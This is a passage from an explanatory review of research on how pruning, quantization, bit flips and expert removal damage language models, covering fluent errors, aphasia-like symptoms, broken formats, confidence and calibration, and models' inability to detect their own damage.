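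The errors could be fluent. The correct decoding of one message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It apparently got too little information from the cipher to recover the sentence and filled the gap with plausible English.

Damage could have the same effect if it weakens question-specific information more than general information about what usually comes next. The invented example below splits each logit into those two parts.

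| Next token | Specific signal | General plausibility | Intact total | Total with specific signal halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Sydney | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| An ungrammatical token | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The intact model prefers Canberra to Sydney by 73% to 27%. After the damage, it prefers Sydney, the more familiar name, by 62% to 38%. The error is fluent because the ungrammatical token is still much less likely.

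McCoy and colleagues did not damage any models. This explanation predicts both the early loss of rare answers and the drift towards familiar answers that Wang and Bagci measured. Rare answers remained more fragile even among questions with similar margins, so small margins alone don't explain the pattern. But Wang and Bagci did not separate the specific signal from general plausibility inside a model, so they can't show that damage weakens one more than the other.

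A damaged model also tends towards probable text only if enough of the network survives. When Lad and colleagues deleted the first layer, the model spread its probability thinly over many tokens instead of falling back on one common token, which is likely to produce gibberish.

### Recovering from a bad token

Even if damage produces a bad token, the text that follows may be fluent. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the common belief that a model's mistakes compound as it writes. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia and had it continue four kinds of opening: real text, its own text, real text with the words scrambled, and random words.

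Given a scrambled passage about an air force officer, the model wrote a normal sentence in which a named wing commander replaced the officer in October 1942. Even when given random words, it wrote text with recognizable sentence structure. On a standard measure of similarity to real text, continuations of genuine openings scored 6% to 10% higher than continuations of scrambled ones, and almost the same as continuations of the model's own text. This measure compares wording, so it can't show whether a wing commander really replaced the officer.

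In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how such recovery happens by training small transformers, without feed-forward layers, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models saw only clean sequences in training but could often continue one in which some numbers were wrong. To trace this, Garg and Beck replaced the internal signals at one position at a time with those from a clean run. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, the replacement had the most effect at the corrupted positions. By the fourth or fifth layer, it had more effect at the clean positions, and near the end almost all of the effect was at the position where the model predicts the next number. This suggests the network recovers by drawing on the intact parts of the sequence.

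In both of these studies the text was damaged and the weights were intact. A brief computation fault is similar, because it spoils one step and an undamaged network carries out the rest. Sun and colleagues found that models tolerated faults better on reasoning tasks when they reasoned step by step, and they suggest that the models can recover from corrupted tokens along the way, although a wrong step can also carry through to the final answer. They also found that two fine-tuned models resisted computation faults better with beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and picks the most probable one at the end. This is probably because a bad token makes its continuation less probable, so the program can switch to another. A pruned model, by contrast, must recover using the same weights that caused the mistake.

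A damaged network probably recovers more easily from garbled text than from false statements, although none of these experiments tested that directly. A garbled word clashes with the text around it, and the most probable next words usually lead back to normal sentences. The wrong answer "Sydney" doesn't clash with "The capital of Australia is", so the most probable next words suit Sydney, perhaps a remark about its harbour.

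## When does damage become visible?

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl. The intact model wrote a few ordinary sentences. After they set one weight matrix in its first layer to zero, it wrote "the" over and over. So whatever keeps a damaged model's text well-formed can fail, and when it fails depends on more than the amount of damage.

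### Symptoms in more than half of the answers

Aphasia is the loss of language abilities after brain damage, often from a stroke. Clinicians describe it by listing symptoms, and Roll and colleagues did the same for damaged language models. They tested five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about 1 billion weights. Each layer of these models has seven weight matrices, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part. The researchers set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix to zero, then gave the model 20 prompts. Some prompts asked for a short description, for example of a first job. Others asked the model to repeat a word, to say whether people cut grass with an axe, or to pick the animal with a mane from six choices.

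Damaging different matrices and layers at different doses produced 112,426 outputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, checked each output for 21 symptoms, including repetition, invented words, missing function words and drifting off topic. It found at least one symptom in 59.4% of the outputs after feed-forward damage and in 56.8% after attention damage.

The intact models had many of the same symptoms as the damaged ones, which weakens the evidence that damage is visible. On open-ended prompts, the average rate of repetition, stock phrases and drifting off topic was 33.4% in the damaged models and 32.3% in the intact ones. Problems with meaning were about as common in both, at 4.3% and 4.4%. Halting, broken-off sentences appeared only after damage, but their average rate was just 1.3%.

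The intact models scored badly partly because they always chose the most likely token, which encourages loops, and partly because two of the five were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to answer requests. The averages combine very different doses, from a quarter of one late matrix to the whole of an early one, so they hide the cases where a model collapsed completely.

The way a program picks tokens can cause or hide a symptom. When Roll and colleagues sampled tokens from a damaged Gemma at random according to their probabilities and penalized repetition, its loops disappeared. Damage to the feed-forward gate matrix, which controls how strongly each neuron responds, still made its answers drift off topic more often than damage to an attention matrix did. Many chat programs sample tokens in a similar way, so their users may see fewer loops than these experiments suggest.

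### What the symptom scores miss

The scores measure the language of an answer, not whether it is true. The symptom closest to a factual error is using a related word in place of the right one, such as "fork" for "knife". In Roll and colleagues' example of a symptom-free answer, the intact model says the girl is holding a small blue toy, although the prompt mentions no toy. A damaged model could invent any number of such details and still get a perfect score.

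The scores are also unreliable for the worst breakdowns. Removing the gate matrices from the first 13 of Gemma's 26 layers reduced its answers to punctuation marks, which no item on the checklist describes well. In one round of scoring, the share of answers marked as having a symptom fell from 100% with three-quarters of those matrices removed to 90% with all of them removed.

Scorers also disagree. A small Gemma model agreed with 93.6% of Gemini's judgements on a sample of 300 outputs, but a Qwen model's agreement on another 500 was barely better than chance. Comparisons between kinds of damage are therefore more reliable than the rate of any single symptom.

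### Place, size and further training

In the models with 1 billion weights, damage to early layers caused the most symptoms, and damage more than about 70% of the way through the network caused almost none. Missing function words and very short sentences were most common after damage to the first layers, while false starts and malformed words peaked after damage about 60% of the way through.

Damage in a model's late layers can still change the answer. When Huang and colleagues injected bit flips into Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy fell slightly more for flips in the last three layers than for flips in earlier ones. That was a different model and a different kind of damage, but the result suggests that clean text after a late-layer fault is weak evidence that the answer is unaffected.

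Concentrated damage is also more visible than scattered damage. Gemma's key matrices help determine which earlier words the model attends to. Removing them from the first 13 layers took out 3.8 million weights, about 0.4% of the model, and cut its average answer from 27 words to 3. When Roll and colleagues removed the same number of weights at random, the average stayed at 27.

Larger models needed more damage before symptoms appeared. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single component from one layer caused no detectable symptoms, and removing two at once caused very few. Damaging several layers together brought symptoms back. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in the gate matrices made 41% of the answers loop, while zeroing the same fraction in the key matrices affected only 2%.

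Part of this difference comes from how much of the network is removed. The layers of Qwen2.5-7B contain 196 matrices, while those of a 16-layer model contain 112, so removing one matrix takes away a smaller share of Qwen2.5-7B.

The larger model showed no symptoms, but that doesn't prove it was making fluent errors instead. Roll and colleagues removed 75% of one middle-layer matrix and gave the model 20 questions about grammar and meaning. Its accuracy did not fall, though a test this short could easily miss a small loss. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, removing the same share of one early gate matrix cut accuracy on grammar questions by 52.5 percentage points.

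Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to answer requests, reduced the number of symptoms by 81% but hardly changed which symptoms followed which kind of damage. Some of the reduction may not reflect resistance to damage, because even an intact base model often strays from the question. Damage was easiest to see in this experiment under conditions that are unusual in practice, since most people use instruction-tuned models, and most of those have far more than 1 billion weights.

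### Do damaged models fail like patients?

Fluent error in AI models resembles Wernicke's aphasia, in which people speak fluently but make little sense. Broca's aphasia, by contrast, makes speech halting and ungrammatical.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, claim to have produced both forms of aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's, by choosing which components to damage. They trained copies of two models on transcripts of patients with each condition and ranked the components by how much they contributed to the training. They then scrambled the top 2% in the original models. When asked "How are you today?", one model with Broca-linked damage answered only "Yes", and another with Wernicke-linked damage answered "You are not an AI model." Random damage of the same size left the replies coherent.

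Scores on a clinical language test also fell further after targeted damage than after random damage. However, the researchers report only a total score, which measures the severity of an impairment and can't distinguish the two syndromes. In the model without experts (interchangeable sub-networks), both kinds of targeted damage led to similar final totals. The evidence for two distinct syndromes therefore depends heavily on a few sample replies.

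Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) made a more precise comparison in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. They showed 158 pictures to LLaVA 1.6, a model that can describe images, after adding noise to one layer of its 13-billion-weight language network. They sorted its one-word answers into seven categories, including related words ("moth" for "butterfly"), non-words ("flitterfly") and failures to answer. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, noise strength and share of the layer affected to find a match for each of 278 stroke patients. For 79.5% of the patients, they found a combination that matched in all seven categories, and simulated comparisons suggested this was unlikely to be a coincidence.

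Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 samples of human speech, mostly from people with aphasia, with the same checklist they used for the models. The differences were large:

| Symptom | Human samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Drifting off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

In a smaller set that speech experts labelled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the pattern of a classical syndrome, compared with none of 255 model outputs.

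These results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues chose components for their link to a syndrome, and Yang and colleagues searched thousands of settings for the best match to each patient. Both approaches can show that some damage imitates aphasia, but not that damage usually does. Naming a picture in one word also leaves little room for repetition or drift, the two most common symptoms in the models that Roll and colleagues tested. The most useful difference for recognizing a damaged model is that it hardly ever struggles to find a word, whereas patients often do.

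The picture-naming experiment also shows that a model's size alone doesn't keep damage hidden. Noise in a single layer of a 13-billion-weight network produced non-words, although removing one component from a layer of the 7-billion-weight Qwen produced no symptoms. The noise was severe, typically changing a weight by more than the weight's own size, so that 0.5 might become 1.3 or −0.3. Noise is probably harder for later layers to compensate for than removal, because a noisy matrix adds nonsense to the running total while a zeroed one adds nothing.

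### Collapse from a handful of bits

The same amount of random damage can have very different effects on a model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, stored the weights of four models as 8-bit integers and flipped about three in every 10,000 bits at random, running 1,000 trials for each model. In Qwen2.5-7B, each trial flipped about 15.7 million bits, but the model's perplexity rose above 100 in only 3.4% of trials, once reaching about 32,500. (A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones.) For the other three models, perplexity rose above 100 in only 0.1% or 0.2% of trials.

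Liu and Chen then used the model's gradients to find the most harmful bits to flip. Between 2 and 18 of these flips were enough to push each of eight models, including Qwen2.5-7B, past 100. The same model can survive millions of flips when the bits are chosen at random.

To find out why, they traced several collapses in OPT-125M, a small older model from Meta, back to single bits. The bits they found belonged to weights that read the same entry in the layer's list of input numbers. That entry reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The immediate error from a corrupted weight is

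change in output = input × change in weight

Even in an 8-bit integer, which has no exponent, flipping the top bit turns 3 into −125. If each integer step represents 0.01, the weight changes from 0.03 to −1.25. The resulting output error grows with the input, from about 0.26 for an input of 0.2 to about 7.7 for an input of 6, and it spreads through every later layer.

Liu and Chen tested this explanation by spreading the large inputs over many entries and adjusting the weights to match, so that the intact model computed almost the same result as before. An input of 6 spread evenly over 1,024 entries becomes about 0.19 in each. After this change, none of the 4,000 random trials ended in collapse, and the highest perplexity for Qwen2.5-7B was 8.43. These results are good evidence that the large inputs cause the fragility.

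They measured perplexity and did not examine written answers. A model with a perplexity in the thousands almost certainly writes gibberish, as models often did after top-bit flips in the tests by Sun and colleagues. A model whose perplexity stays just under 100 counts as a survivor, though it may predict text far worse than the intact model and could be making errors of any kind.

### Long answers show more damage than short ones

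The same damaged model can look undamaged on one task and broken on another. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested this in *Prune, Don't Merge* with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers removed 25% or 50% of the experts from two models with about 30 billion weights, either by deleting them or by merging them into the remaining ones.

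They work at the web-hosting company Hostinger and used five jobs from its products, with 2,000 requests for each. In one job, the model writes a complete marketing email as a web page inside JSON. In another, it describes a domain name in one or two sentences in a requested language. A third asks it only for a product's category. These are the results for Qwen3-30B:

| Version of the model | Emails that ran to the length cap (of 2,000) | Non-English descriptions with an English opening | Non-English descriptions in the wrong language | Product categories accepted |
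|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 3.3% | 0.2% | 81.7% |
| 25% of experts deleted | 14 | 11.5% | 0.2% | 80.7% |
| 50% deleted | 102 | 17.0% | 6.7% | 75.0% |
| 25% merged | 61 | 39.6% | 2.4% | 76.7% |
| 50% merged | 215 | 23.2% | 10.0% | 71.3% |

The runaway emails repeated text until they reached the cap of 32,768 tokens, about twelve times the length of a typical answer from the intact model. The English openings came from the prompt, which asked for a description beginning with "This domain is", translated into the requested language. The compressed models often copied the English words and then switched languages, as in "This dominio es", which any Spanish speaker would notice.

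Nobody would notice a wrong product category without checking the product. In the categorization task, the software let the model choose only tokens that fit the required format, so at least 99.9% of its answers were valid JSON, however badly compression had damaged the model. Many answers could also change with little effect on the average score. With 25% of the experts deleted, the share of accepted categories fell by just one percentage point, but only 78.0% of the categories matched the intact model's.

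Length explains part of the contrast. With half the experts deleted, 5.1% of the emails got stuck in a loop. If every token were equally likely to start a loop, the risk would be about one in 50,000 per token. A typical category is 11 tokens long, so only about one in 5,000 would loop. The real risk surely varies from token to token, but the calculation shows why someone who sees only short answers could go a long time without seeing a visible fault.

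Most of the damage to the emails was in their form. With half the experts deleted, 92% of the fall in the quality score came from failures of basic requirements, such as valid JSON or a layout that fits a phone screen. Emails that met the requirements scored 76.5 out of 100, compared with 79.2 for the intact model. The small gap doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge, because a marketing email contains few facts to get wrong.

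Faults like these also occur without damage. Before compression, the other model in the study, NVIDIA's Nemotron, returned invalid JSON for 544 of the 2,000 emails and used the wrong language in 14.0% of its non-English descriptions. Visible faults are therefore weak evidence of damage in a model like this.

### Broken form around a right answer

Demanding formats break early. Relative to choosing among options, Wang and Bagci put the rate of decline at about 1.5 for bare answers and 8 for answers written twice. Under their exponential formula, a dose that leaves 95% of the ability to give bare answers leaves

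0.95^(8/1.5) ≈ 0.76

of the ability to write the answer twice correctly. At that dose, a user who only reads bare answers would see a small loss, while one who needs the stricter format would see about a quarter of the right responses fail.

Most of those failures were the broken templates described earlier, which usually still contained the right answer. When a damaged model failed a question in the write-it-twice format, it answered that question correctly 69% of the time if it could write a bare answer. The reverse happened only 1% to 4% of the time.

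Strict grading can make damage look worse than it is. Wang and Bagci compared it with a looser measure that counted any reply containing the right answer. When a compressed model had lost about half its score in the write-it-twice format, the loss under strict grading was 2.0 to 2.3 times as large as under the looser measure. For JSON it was 1.0 to 1.8 times as large, and for bare answers the two measures agreed.

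In ordinary use, Qwen3-30B with 25% of its experts merged often left the first few words of its non-English descriptions in English. An automated judge passed only 55.1% of all its non-English descriptions, compared with 92.6% for the intact model. Among the descriptions that kept to the requested language throughout, 94.4% passed, close to the intact model's 95.8%, so the compressed model could still write an acceptable description.

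A model can also get the content wrong while keeping the expected form, as happened in nearly all the wrong bare answers in Wang and Bagci's study. Software that forces every reply into valid JSON, as Hostinger's did for product categories, makes such errors harder to see because it removes the broken templates but not the wrong answers.

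## Does a damaged model's confidence fall with its accuracy?

A wrong product category in valid JSON looks just like a right one, but the model also assigns it a probability. If that probability dropped whenever damage made an answer wrong, software could use it to withhold errors that readers might not notice. On multiple-choice questions, the evidence so far suggests that confidence usually falls less than accuracy. The evidence on written answers is harder to interpret, partly because researchers measure confidence in different ways.

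### Newly wrong answers

Wu and colleagues come closest to answering the question because they looked at lost knowledge, meaning questions that a model got right before compression and wrong after it. They had compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B write out answers to questions from PopQA and Head-to-Tail. To measure confidence, they took the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, then rescaled it using a sample of questions with known answers.

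After mild compression, the median confidence in newly wrong answers was about 0.5. These are the PopQA results for Llama:

| Compression | Right answers lost | Median confidence, obscure subjects | Middling subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 22.3% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 22.6% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 35.0% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

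ShortGPT removes the layers with the lowest Block Influence. On Head-to-Tail, the medians for the same three settings ranged from 0.51 to 0.67.

In the table, Llama is most confident in its errors about popular subjects, but this doesn't hold in general. Of the 105 combinations of model and compression setting, 55 (about half) had a higher median for popular subjects than for obscure ones on PopQA, and 78 did on Head-to-Tail.

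The loss figures are shares of the questions that the intact model answered correctly. Wu and colleagues describe them this way in their text, but their formula divides the number of lost answers by the number of all questions. The text must be correct, because the intact Llama answered only 26.0% of the PopQA questions correctly. It could not have lost correct answers on 35% of all the questions, let alone the 99.4% reported for the most damaging pruning. Losing 22% to 35% of its correct answers means losing correct answers on about 6% to 9% of all the questions.

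### Is 0.5 confident?

Whether these errors count as confident depends on the rescaling method, isotonic regression. Wu and colleagues set aside 20% of the questions and compared the raw confidence of each answer with whether it was right. The method then finds the curve that best predicts the share of right answers from raw confidence without ever sloping down.

Suppose four equal groups of answers have raw confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and accuracies of 20%, 50%, 40% and 80%. The two middle accuracies are out of order, so the method pools those groups and assigns both 45%. An answer with a raw confidence of 0.8 then gets a rescaled confidence of 0.45. Wu and colleagues fitted such a curve for the intact model and for each compressed one, then applied it to the remaining 80% of the questions.

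On this scale, a confidence of 0.5 means that about half of the answers with a similar raw probability are right. Few people would call that confident, and it isn't evidence of overconfidence. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.5, about 50 of them will be wrong. Anyone who looks only at the wrong answers, as Wu and colleagues did, will therefore find moderately confident errors even in such a model.

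Their result does support the narrower claim that the lost answers had higher confidence than average. Isotonic regression makes the average confidence equal to the accuracy on the questions used to fit the curve. Llama was right about a quarter of the time before compression, and mild compression changed its accuracy little, so its average rescaled confidence was probably about 0.25. The lost answers had roughly twice that. This makes sense because the intact model could answer those questions, so they are easier than most. A program that withheld the least confident answers would therefore let many of these errors through.

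A user without an answer key can't do the rescaling and has at most the raw probability, which may be well above or below the rescaled one.

### When compression is severe

Wu and colleagues also quantized Llama more heavily with GPTQ. Going from 4 bits to 3 and then 2 raised the share of lost answers from 22.3% to 53.0% and then 97.3%. The median confidence in lost answers about obscure subjects fell from 0.50 to 0.38 and then 0.03.

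Confidence seems to fall with accuracy, but much of this effect comes from the rescaling. When nearly every answer is wrong, the fitted curve gives nearly every answer a confidence close to zero, however high the raw probabilities are. The 0.03 figure therefore doesn't show that the 2-bit model's raw probabilities collapsed.

Confidence doesn't always fall steadily as damage increases. When ShortGPT removed 15% of Qwen's layers instead of 10%, the share of lost answers rose from 58.3% to 61.2%, but median confidence in lost answers about obscure subjects also rose, from 0.62 to 0.72.

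For another quantization method, OmniQuant, Wu and colleagues report that confidence stayed around 0.4 at 2 bits, although Llama's accuracy had fallen below 2%. This would be the most worrying result in the study, but it is hard to reconcile with the rescaling, which should make average confidence match accuracy. At that accuracy, Llama must have lost at least 24% of all the questions. If half of those answers had a confidence of 0.4 or more, they alone would bring the average over all questions to nearly 0.05, while accuracy was at most 0.0185. With thousands of questions, sampling error is unlikely to explain that gap, so either the curve failed for this model or the figure comes from some other calculation. Until someone resolves this, the result is weak evidence that confidence persists when accuracy collapses.

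### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

Wang and Bagci did not rescale anything, so their results are a better guide to a model's own probabilities. Using the choice format, they divided each listed answer's probability by the total for all the listed answers and took the largest result as the model's confidence. They found that this confidence fell more slowly than accuracy as damage increased. They had not preregistered the analysis, and they label it exploratory.

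A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If there are only two options and the log-probability of the right one exceeds that of the wrong one by m, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−|m|))

When a model chooses between two answers, it picks the one with the higher logit, and its confidence depends on how far apart the two logits are. If damage moves the right answer's logit from 5 above the wrong answer's to 5 below it, the model switches to the wrong answer and its confidence stays at 99.3%.

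Gaps of this size are common. The average margins that Wang and Bagci measured ranged from about 11 to 42 in the intact Qwen2.5-14B and from about −1 to 17 in the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. If every question in a two-option test has a margin of 11, and damage shifts each margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10, about 14% of the margins become negative and accuracy falls from 100% to 86%. Average confidence falls only from almost 100% to about 97%, because few of the shifted margins end up close to zero.

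The errors in this example have an average gap of about 5, compared with 13.5 for the right answers, so their confidence tends to be lower. But these gaps correspond to confidences of 99.3% and 99.9999%, which would both look certain to a user. Mild damage should produce lower-confidence errors, since it can only change answers whose top two options were nearly tied.

The multiple-choice format can also hide a loss of confidence. Suppose an intact model gives two listed answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and the damaged model gives them 0.0006 and 0.0002 because most of its probability has moved to other text. If confidence is the first answer's share of the two answers' combined probability, it is 75% in both cases. Wang and Bagci's result therefore applies to choosing between given answers, and confidence in answers the model writes itself might fall faster.

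Wang and Bagci also used the AUC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They sorted the results for all eight models into accuracy bands 0.1 wide and compared damaged and intact models within each band. They did this instead of comparing a damaged model with its intact version on the same test because the test is harder for the damaged model, and difficulty can itself change the AUC. They included only tests with at least ten right and ten wrong answers.

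If a damaged model on an easy test has the same AUC as an intact model on a hard test, at equal accuracy, its confidence is just as useful for ranking answers. If its AUC is lower, damage has made the ranking worse as well as the answers. Wang and Bagci chart the differences for each band, but in their discussion they rely on the slower fall in confidence and draw no conclusion from these differences.

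### What quantization does to confidence

The same separation between confidence and accuracy appears in earlier work on quantization. Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, used GPTQ to store the weights of models from four families at 4 bits. They treated each candidate answer's probability as the product of its token probabilities and compared the candidates. On HellaSwag, where the candidates are endings to a short description, the models of about 7 billion weights gave these averages:

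| Model | Accuracy before | Probability of the right answer, before → after | Confidence in the chosen answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46.5% | 46.2% → 45.2% | 96.3% → 96.3% |
| OPT | 50.5% | 50.4% → 49.8% | 96.5% → 96.5% |
| Mistral | 61.3% | 61.1% → 59.7% | 96.9% → 96.9% |
| LLaMA | 56.9% | 56.8% → 53.7% | 96.8% → 96.5% |

Proskurina and colleagues emphasize that quantization lowers confidence in the right answer, and the fall was statistically significant in all four models. The table suggests this is mainly because the models chose the right ending less often, not because they became less confident in their choices. They gave one ending nearly all the probability, so the right ending usually got either almost all of it or almost none. Its average probability is therefore almost the same as the accuracy, as the two columns show.

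Quantization hardly changed the models' confidence in their chosen answers. In LLaMA, that confidence fell by 0.3 percentage points, while the probability assigned to the right answer fell by 3.1. When the models were wrong, their average confidence was between 95% and 96% both before and after quantization. The changes in confidence on wrong answers were tiny and not significant, and Mistral's confidence rose slightly, although Proskurina and colleagues describe the quantized models as less confident in their wrong answers too.

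The study also found that quantization changed confidence most on the questions where the intact model had been unsure. This could mean that damage affects uncertain knowledge more, but some of the pattern follows from the way softmax works. Suppose quantization lowers the logit of one of two options by 0.4 relative to the other on every question. A probability of 95% for that option then falls to about 93%, while a probability of 50% falls to about 40%. The same change in logits has over four times the effect on the uncertain answer. Comparing logits instead of probabilities would show whether softmax explains the whole pattern.

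These models all date from 2023 or earlier and were badly overconfident before compression. Singh and Sajjad tested some newer models, such as Qwen2.5, and had each one answer with a single token so that long candidate answers could not inflate the gaps. They measured confidence as the highest probability among the possible labels. It usually changed little, though it fell slightly at 4 bits.

Singh and Sajjad's exceptions don't follow one pattern. The 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14% of its accuracy at recognizing toxic comments, and its confidence fell by 13%. On PIQA, the same model's confidence fell by 11%, but they don't list that task among the large losses of accuracy. The 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17% of its accuracy on film reviews, but they don't include this case among their examples of large falls in confidence. So a change in confidence, or the lack of one, doesn't reliably show whether a model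 has lost much accuracy.

### Confidence in different subjects

Light quantization may leave confidence useful for ranking answers even where it no longer matches accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested Llama-3-8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 and at about 5 bits per weight. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. That average is the logarithm of the geometric mean that Wu and colleagues start from, so it ranks answers in the same order and gives the same AUC.

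| Subject | AUC at 16 bits | AUC at about 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 |

In every subject, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but not by much. An AUC of 0.68 means that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one about two times in three. Quantization changed the AUC by no more than 0.04, raising it in one subject and lowering it in three.

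Cacioli stresses that the order of the subjects was the same at both precisions. But two random orders of four subjects would match one time in 24, and the AUCs for history and geography were almost equal at 16 bits. The small changes in the AUCs are more informative than the order. The comparison covers only one model and one mild reduction in precision, and Cacioli ran it to find out why his planned experiment had failed.

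Cacioli's main claim is that quantization rearranges which subjects have the most informative confidence. He bases this on a different measure, the M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) by d′ (how well the model does the task itself). A ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the model's performance allows. Arts questions went from the highest ratio of the four subjects at 16 bits (0.862/0.559, or 1.54) to the lowest at about 5 bits (0.540/0.891, or 0.61).

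The M-ratio may be too unstable to support that. Dividing by a small d′ magnifies errors, and Cacioli warns that the ratio is unreliable when d′ is below 0.5, as it was for science at both precisions. Science had the highest ratio of the four subjects in the new 5-bit test, but the lowest in his earlier test of the same model, which was also at about 5 bits but used different questions. If changing the questions can move a subject from last to first, quantization needn't be the cause when a subject's rank changes between precisions. The AUC is the safer measure, and Cacioli also recommends it.

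### How calibration error misleads

Many studies summarize all this with calibration error, which can improve as a model gets worse. Suppose an intact model is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 0.80, and severe damage reduces these to 2% and 0.03. If all the answers fall into one bin, then

intact model: |0.70 − 0.80| = 0.10

collapsed model: |0.02 − 0.03| = 0.01

The collapsed model seems ten times better calibrated, but nobody would want to use it.

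Milder damage can also improve the score. If an intact model is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 0.70, its error is 0.10. If damage then lowers its accuracy to 70% without changing its confidence, its error is zero. The same damage worsens the score of a model that is already overconfident. In the study by Proskurina and colleagues, for example, LLaMA's calibration error on HellaSwag rose from 37.8 to about 41.9 percentage points. This may partly explain why Singh and Sajjad found no consistent effect of quantization on calibration. In their tests, the error generally stayed level or rose in the Qwen models and fell in Mistral.

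Wu and colleagues found that calibration error fell in 100 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting on PopQA, and in 95 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. Even apart from the collapsed models, this is weak evidence of better reliability. Each compressed model had its own fitted curve, so the remaining error measures how well that curve worked on new questions, not whether the compressed model's raw probabilities were closer to the truth than the intact model's.

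### What recalibration can restore

The rescaling that complicates Wu and colleagues' results is also a practical way to make a damaged model's confidence values match its actual accuracy. Cacioli cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that found this recalibration works on quantized models.

Besides isotonic regression, a common method is temperature scaling, which Proskurina and colleagues suggest building into quantization. It divides every logit z by the same number T before the softmax step:

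p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 shrinks the gaps between options, which lowers the confidence. In the example with margins of 11 and random shifts of 10, a T of about 4.5 gives perfect calibration. The confidence in a typical error, with a gap of 5, then falls from 99.3% to 75%, while the confidence in a typical right answer, with a gap of 13.5, falls to about 95%. A user could now see the difference between the two, which was less than one percentage point in the raw probabilities.

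Recalibration doesn't change the model's answers, though. Dividing all the logits by the same number leaves the same option ranked highest, so a model that was 86% accurate stays 86% accurate.

Recalibration also can't separate answers that had the same confidence to begin with. The invented damaged model in the first section gave 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and got 30 of them right, and gave 40 answers a confidence of 0.5 and got 10 right. Recalibration would change the 0.9 to 0.5 and the 0.5 to 0.25. This cuts the calibration error from 0.34 to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.63. A program that accepts only answers with confidence above 0.8 would accept 60 answers before recalibration, half of them wrong, and none afterwards. This is safer, but the program still can't pick out the 30 right answers among the 60.

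In the extreme case, confidence is unrelated to correctness, and the AUC is 0.5. Recalibration can still bring the calibration error to zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy. But that confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

Rescaling confidence does not improve how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and more training may not either. Cacioli's original experiment trained the 16-bit Llama-3-8B to be more confident in its right answers to science questions. The average gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152, but the two groups still overlapped and meta-d′ did not improve.

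A single curve can also hide differences between kinds of question. After Wu and colleagues' rescaling, compression changed the overall calibration error on PopQA by at most 2.5 percentage points, but by as much as 7.7 points within a single popularity group. Someone who mostly asks about obscure subjects might therefore need a separate curve, and enough obscure questions with known answers to fit it.

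The main drawback is the need for those known answers. Wu and colleagues used 20% of each question set, or about 2,800 questions for PopQA, and needed the compressed model's own answers to them. A company that quantizes a model can do this once before release. But a hardware fault that appears later changes the weights again without warning, and the old curve is still applied to the new probabilities.

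## Can a model tell that it has been damaged?

A user without an answer key for recalibration could instead ask the model whether anything is wrong with it. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tried this with quantized models and found that the replies did not indicate the models' actual condition. Anosognosia is the medical term for being unaware of one's own impairment.

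### Asking the model directly

Izawa and colleagues compared the 16-bit versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B with 8-bit and 4-bit versions that they made using GPTQ, AWQ and plain rounding (round-to-nearest). They asked every version three questions: whether it had any internal modification, whether it used quantized weights, and whether its weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They asked each question in 240 wordings and varied the order of the options. The models had to answer without first reasoning step by step.

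Even the 16-bit models couldn't answer reliably, so the researchers looked for differences between versions. The 8-bit models answered much as the 16-bit ones did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B answered more often that it was quantized, but the answers from Llama and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. The 4-bit results also varied widely between quantization methods, with error margins of almost 20%. In a second test, each model first answered an ordinary question, and that answer was in its context when it was asked about its own condition. This didn't consistently improve the results.

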